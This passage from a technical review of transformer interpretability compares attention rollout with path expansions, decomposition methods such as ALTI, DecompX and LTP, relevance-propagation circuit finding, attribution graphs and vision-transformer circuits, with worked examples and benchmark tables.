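X″ = X + sum over h of A(h) X W(h) + sum over g of B(g) X U(g) + sum over g and h of B(g) A(h) X W(h) U(g)

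Each term is a path through the network. The first path uses only the residual stream, the next two kinds pass through one head, and the last kind passes through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call the two heads in such a path a virtual attention head, because together they act like a single head with the attention matrix B(g)A(h). Multiplying any term by the output layer's weights gives that path's contribution to every output score.

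The number of paths grows quickly with depth. In ViT-Base, a path can take any of 12 heads or the residual stream in each of 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The expansion also doesn't cover all of ViT. The feed-forward blocks remain nonlinear even when the attention is fixed, and LayerNorm rescales each path by an amount that depends on the input.

### Rollout as a special case

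To get attention rollout from this expansion, replace every value-output matrix with the identity matrix divided by the number of heads H. A layer then computes

X′ = X + (1/H) × sum over h of A(h) X = (I + Ā) X

where Ā is the average of the heads' attention matrices. Twelve layers give (I + Ā₁₂) ⋯ (I + Ā₁) X, and halving each factor gives Abnar and Zuidema's rollout matrix times X. Rollout is therefore an exact description of an attention-only network in which every head copies whole vectors unchanged and all heads are equally strong.

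Each head in ViT-Base has value vectors of length 64, so it can pass on at most 64 independent directions of a 768-dimensional token vector. The twelve heads' value-output matrices could together add up to the identity. Even then, rollout would be correct, up to the weight it gives the residual connection, only if all twelve heads had the same attention pattern. When the patterns differ, the heads move different parts of a token's content to different positions, and averaging the patterns discards which part went where.

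The replacement also discards signs. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have value-output matrices with large negative eigenvalues, and suggest that these heads may delete information. In the extreme case, a head attends only to its own token and its value-output matrix is −I, so the layer's output for that token is X − X = 0. Under rollout, the token would still appear to keep all of its content. Rollout also leaves out the output layer, so its explanation is the same for every class.

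The link between the framework and rollout is best described as shared mathematics, because Elhage and colleagues don't discuss rollout and their derivation doesn't depend on it. They say most of their mathematical observations aren't new, and credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same path structure in a study of what attention networks can express. They also display attention weights multiplied by value vector lengths, and acknowledge that Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced the same idea.

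### Heads that redirect other heads

Rollout follows paths in which one head moves content and another head moves it again. Elhage and colleagues tested how much these paths matter in their two-layer model. They ran the model several times with its attention fixed, each time allowing content to pass through one more head, and compared the prediction errors. Paths through two heads made little difference, although the researchers suspect such paths matter more in larger models.

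A different kind of interaction mattered much more, in which one head affects where a later head attends rather than what it copies. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt". A first-layer head at "Sally" attends to the previous token and records that it was "Aunt". This information goes into the key of "Sally". At the final "Aunt", a second-layer head matches that key, attends to "Sally" and raises the probability of that word coming next. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head.

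If each of these two heads puts all its attention on one token, rollout gives "Sally" and the first "Aunt" 0.25 each. The heatmap looks reasonable because both words mattered, but rollout treats "Aunt" as if its content had been copied into the prediction, when it actually helped the model find "Sally".

Gradient-based methods may miss the first "Aunt". When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, softmax is almost flat, so a small change to the key has little effect. Elhage and colleagues suggest induction heads as a test case for such methods. GAE is vulnerable to the same problem because its gradient for the first head's attention weight passes through the second head's softmax.

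### Decompositions that grew out of rollout

Later methods that explicitly build on rollout still score input tokens but also take the value vectors into account. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace this line of work from the vector lengths measured by Kobayashi and colleagues, through methods that combine such measurements across layers by rollout, to full decompositions of the network.

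Modarressi and colleagues proposed GlobEnc in 2022. It replaces each attention weight with the length of the vector that one token contributes to another, including the effects of residual connections and LayerNorm. Like rollout, it then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, but it measures the residual connection's share for each token instead of setting it at half. Their main result was that GlobEnc correlated more strongly with gradient-based scores than earlier methods did, but for the reasons Neely and colleagues gave, this is weak evidence.

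ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues (also 2022), deals with vectors that cancel out. If a token's new vector y is the sum of contributions t(j), ALTI scores each contribution by how close it comes to the sum:

score(j) = max(0, |y| − |y − t(j)|)

Here |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. Suppose tokens A, B and C contribute (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The contributions of B and C cancel, so y is (3, 0). If credit were proportional to vector length, A would get 43% and B and C 29% each. ALTI gives all the credit to A. It then scales the scores in each row to sum to one and multiplies the layers' score matrices together.

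Both methods reduce each contribution to a single number before moving to the next layer. If a later layer removes exactly the part of a token that came from B, neither method can detect it. DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead stores each token as a sum of vectors, one for every input token, and carries these vectors through all the layers, including the feed-forward blocks, to the classifier. The resulting scores can be positive or negative and depend on the class. On several text classification datasets, DecompX outperformed both gradient-based methods and earlier methods based on vector lengths. However, storing the vectors for ViT-Base would take about 30 million numbers per layer instead of 151,000.

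ALTI-Logit combines this line of work with the circuits framework. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, it follows the residual stream to divide an output score among the attention and feed-forward blocks. It then divides the attention blocks' shares among their input tokens and uses ALTI's matrices to trace those shares back to the original words. It beat rollout and GlobEnc in earlier tests. But it doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions any further back, so part of the score isn't assigned to any input word.

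LTP, a method by Jantsch and colleagues, reverses the direction of the calculation by starting with the vector that the model uses to score the chosen word and carrying it backward to the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass. LTP uses AttnLRP's rule for softmax, so it also builds directly on relevance propagation.

They tested LTP and other methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing the highest-ranked words and, separately, by keeping only those words. The score in the table, where higher is better, is the model's probability for the correct answer with only those words kept minus its probability with them removed, summarised over different numbers of words.

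| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| DePass, a 2025 decomposition method | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Rollout did worse than the last layer's attention on all three datasets, and worse than a random order on the factual statements. Abnar and Zuidema found the opposite in their small subject-verb model. One likely reason for the difference is that Llama is a decoder, and rollout favours early tokens in decoders. Decomposing the network doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, since DePass, which does this, did far worse than chance on film reviews.

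### Relevance propagation for circuits

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of later work based on relevance propagation. It applies LRP rules to find the internal components responsible for a behaviour. Another of its authors, Neel Nanda, had proposed the method that RelP improves. The paper builds on Ali and colleagues' repair of LRP, which Oliver Eberle had worked on, and doesn't cite the two methods from 2021.

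The standard way to test a component is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as

- Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to
- Then, John and Mary went to the shop. Mary gave a book to

The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's output with what that component produced on the second prompt, then measures how far the prediction moves from "Mary" towards "John". Unlike blanking out pixels, this method inserts values that the model produces for ordinary input, but it requires a separate run for every component.

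Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (output on second prompt − output on first prompt) · gradient

Swapping prompts can cause larger changes than the gradient describes. RelP replaces the gradient in the formula with an LRP coefficient, the number LRP multiplies a component's output by to get its relevance.

For a GELU, the LRP coefficient is the function's output divided by its input. Suppose the input is −1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, so the GELU's output rises by 2.11. The gradient at −1 is about −0.08, so attribution patching predicts a change of 3 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.25, which has the wrong sign. The LRP coefficient at −1 is 0.16, which predicts a change of 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. This has the right sign but is far too small.

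Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 pairs of such prompts. The table shows how well each correlated with activation patching, with attribution patching on the left of each arrow and RelP on the right:

| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
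| Feed-forward outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

RelP was better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three kinds of component. The rise from 0.006 to 0.956 is the most extreme result. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. All the prompts came from three sentence templates, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

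The paper's list of available LRP rules includes Ali and colleagues' rule of holding attention constant, but the experiments didn't use it. They held constant only the scale factor in LayerNorm and parts of the activation functions and gates. The gains therefore came from those rules, which is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm caused most of the problems.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that matches verbs to subjects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path for each estimate.

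### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to draw the whole computation behind one predicted word as a graph. They first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using features that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. In an 18-layer model, replacing the feed-forward blocks with the largest transcoder left the most likely next word unchanged for about half the test prompts. For each prompt they studied, they added correction terms so that the model with the transcoder produced exactly the same output as the original.

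They then hold the attention weights and the denominators in the normalisation layers constant. Between two features, the network is now linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

edge(s, t) = activation of s × sum over all paths from s to t of the product of the steps

A step along the residual stream multiplies by the identity matrix, and a step through a head multiplies by the attention weight times the head's value-output matrix. This is the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues, applied between features instead of between the input and the output. Rollout would replace each value-output matrix with a scaled identity and lose the information about which feature passed through.

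Ali and colleagues hold the same two quantities constant, but they do so to conserve relevance. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the practice of freezing attention to the 2021 framework, which predates Ali and colleagues' paper. The practice therefore has a documented origin in the framework, while its similarity to LRP seems to come from shared mathematics.

Another resemblance appears when they simplify the graph, which can have millions of edges. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each feature to sum to one, and put the results in a matrix M. The total influence over paths of every length is

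M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

This method is close to rollout, with features in place of tokens. VTRACE uses the same series for input tokens. The method also shares one of rollout's faults, which is that an edge of −3 counts as much as an edge of +3. The fault does less harm here because it only affects which features stay in the graph, and the remaining edges keep their signs.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter, and those features support "DAG". A heatmap could highlight the same three words, but it wouldn't show that the model used their initials.

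Ameisen and colleagues check such graphs by switching features off in the original model. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a broader comparison, a change had similar effects in the original model and its replacement one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly over further layers. A graph is therefore a hypothesis to test, especially where it describes long chains of steps.

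### Explaining where a head attends

An explanation that holds attention constant doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes the graph essentially useless for many prompts. CP-LRP has the same omission, which AttnLRP addresses by propagating relevance through the softmax.

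Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill it in a different way. The attention score before softmax is a product of the querying token's vector and the attended token's vector, with a learned matrix between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum over i and j of (query feature i)ᵀ W (key feature j)

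plus terms for biases and for what the features fail to capture. If the query has two features and the key has three, the score has six such terms, and a researcher can look for the largest.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms suggested that the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

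The pairs explain the score for one token at a time, but softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores too. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because another name scored low, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find such cases. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another approach, ACC++, which looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. ACC++ needs only one forward pass and no replacement model.

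### Components of vision transformers

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt wrote the final image vector from CLIP's image encoder as a sum with separate terms for each layer, head and patch. CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so the researchers could describe each head by the texts that best match its output. Some heads specialised, for instance in colours, shapes or locations.

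Summing the same terms by patch gives a heatmap for a caption, so this decomposition can show both where the evidence is and which heads supply it. But it covers only direct contributions. If an early head matters because later layers process its output, the decomposition attributes that effect to the later layers.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) follows the computation through all the layers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labels, and described 6,600 of the features by hand. Early features respond to simple patterns within a patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls inside a single patch. Later features are more abstract, such as one in layer 5 that responds to the foreheads of various animals.

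To build a circuit for a class, they first select the most important features in the last layer. They then move back one layer at a time and select the features with the strongest effect on those already chosen:

effect of u through d = (∂score/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − typical value of u)

This is attribution patching along a single edge, using the feature's median over the dataset instead of a second prompt. The paper acknowledges that the replacement model and the patching formula come from work on language models. It also reuses LibraGrad, a method that corrects noisy gradients in ViTs by removing or rescaling some backward paths. This reuse is documented, but none of it comes from rollout or GAE.

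The test of faithfulness measures how much of the class score a circuit preserves on its own, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The results for 1,500 ImageNet photographs were:

| Circuit made of features | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Chosen by total effect on the next layer | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Chosen by effect on features already selected | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
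| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Using selected rather than random features made the largest difference, and correcting the gradients made the second largest. Better backward rules similarly helped RelP. But preserving the score doesn't prove that the features are connected as the circuit indicates. To test the connections, the researchers switched off the features in one layer and measured how far the activity of later features in the circuit fell. In ViT, it fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for a random circuit. This advantage is much smaller than in the faithfulness test, so the evidence for the connections is weaker than the evidence for the choice of features.

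The method averages each feature over all patches, because tracing every pair of patches would produce circuits too large to read. The circuit can therefore show that a forehead feature contributed to "dog", but not where in the photograph the forehead was. To locate it, one has to check which individual patches the feature was active in.
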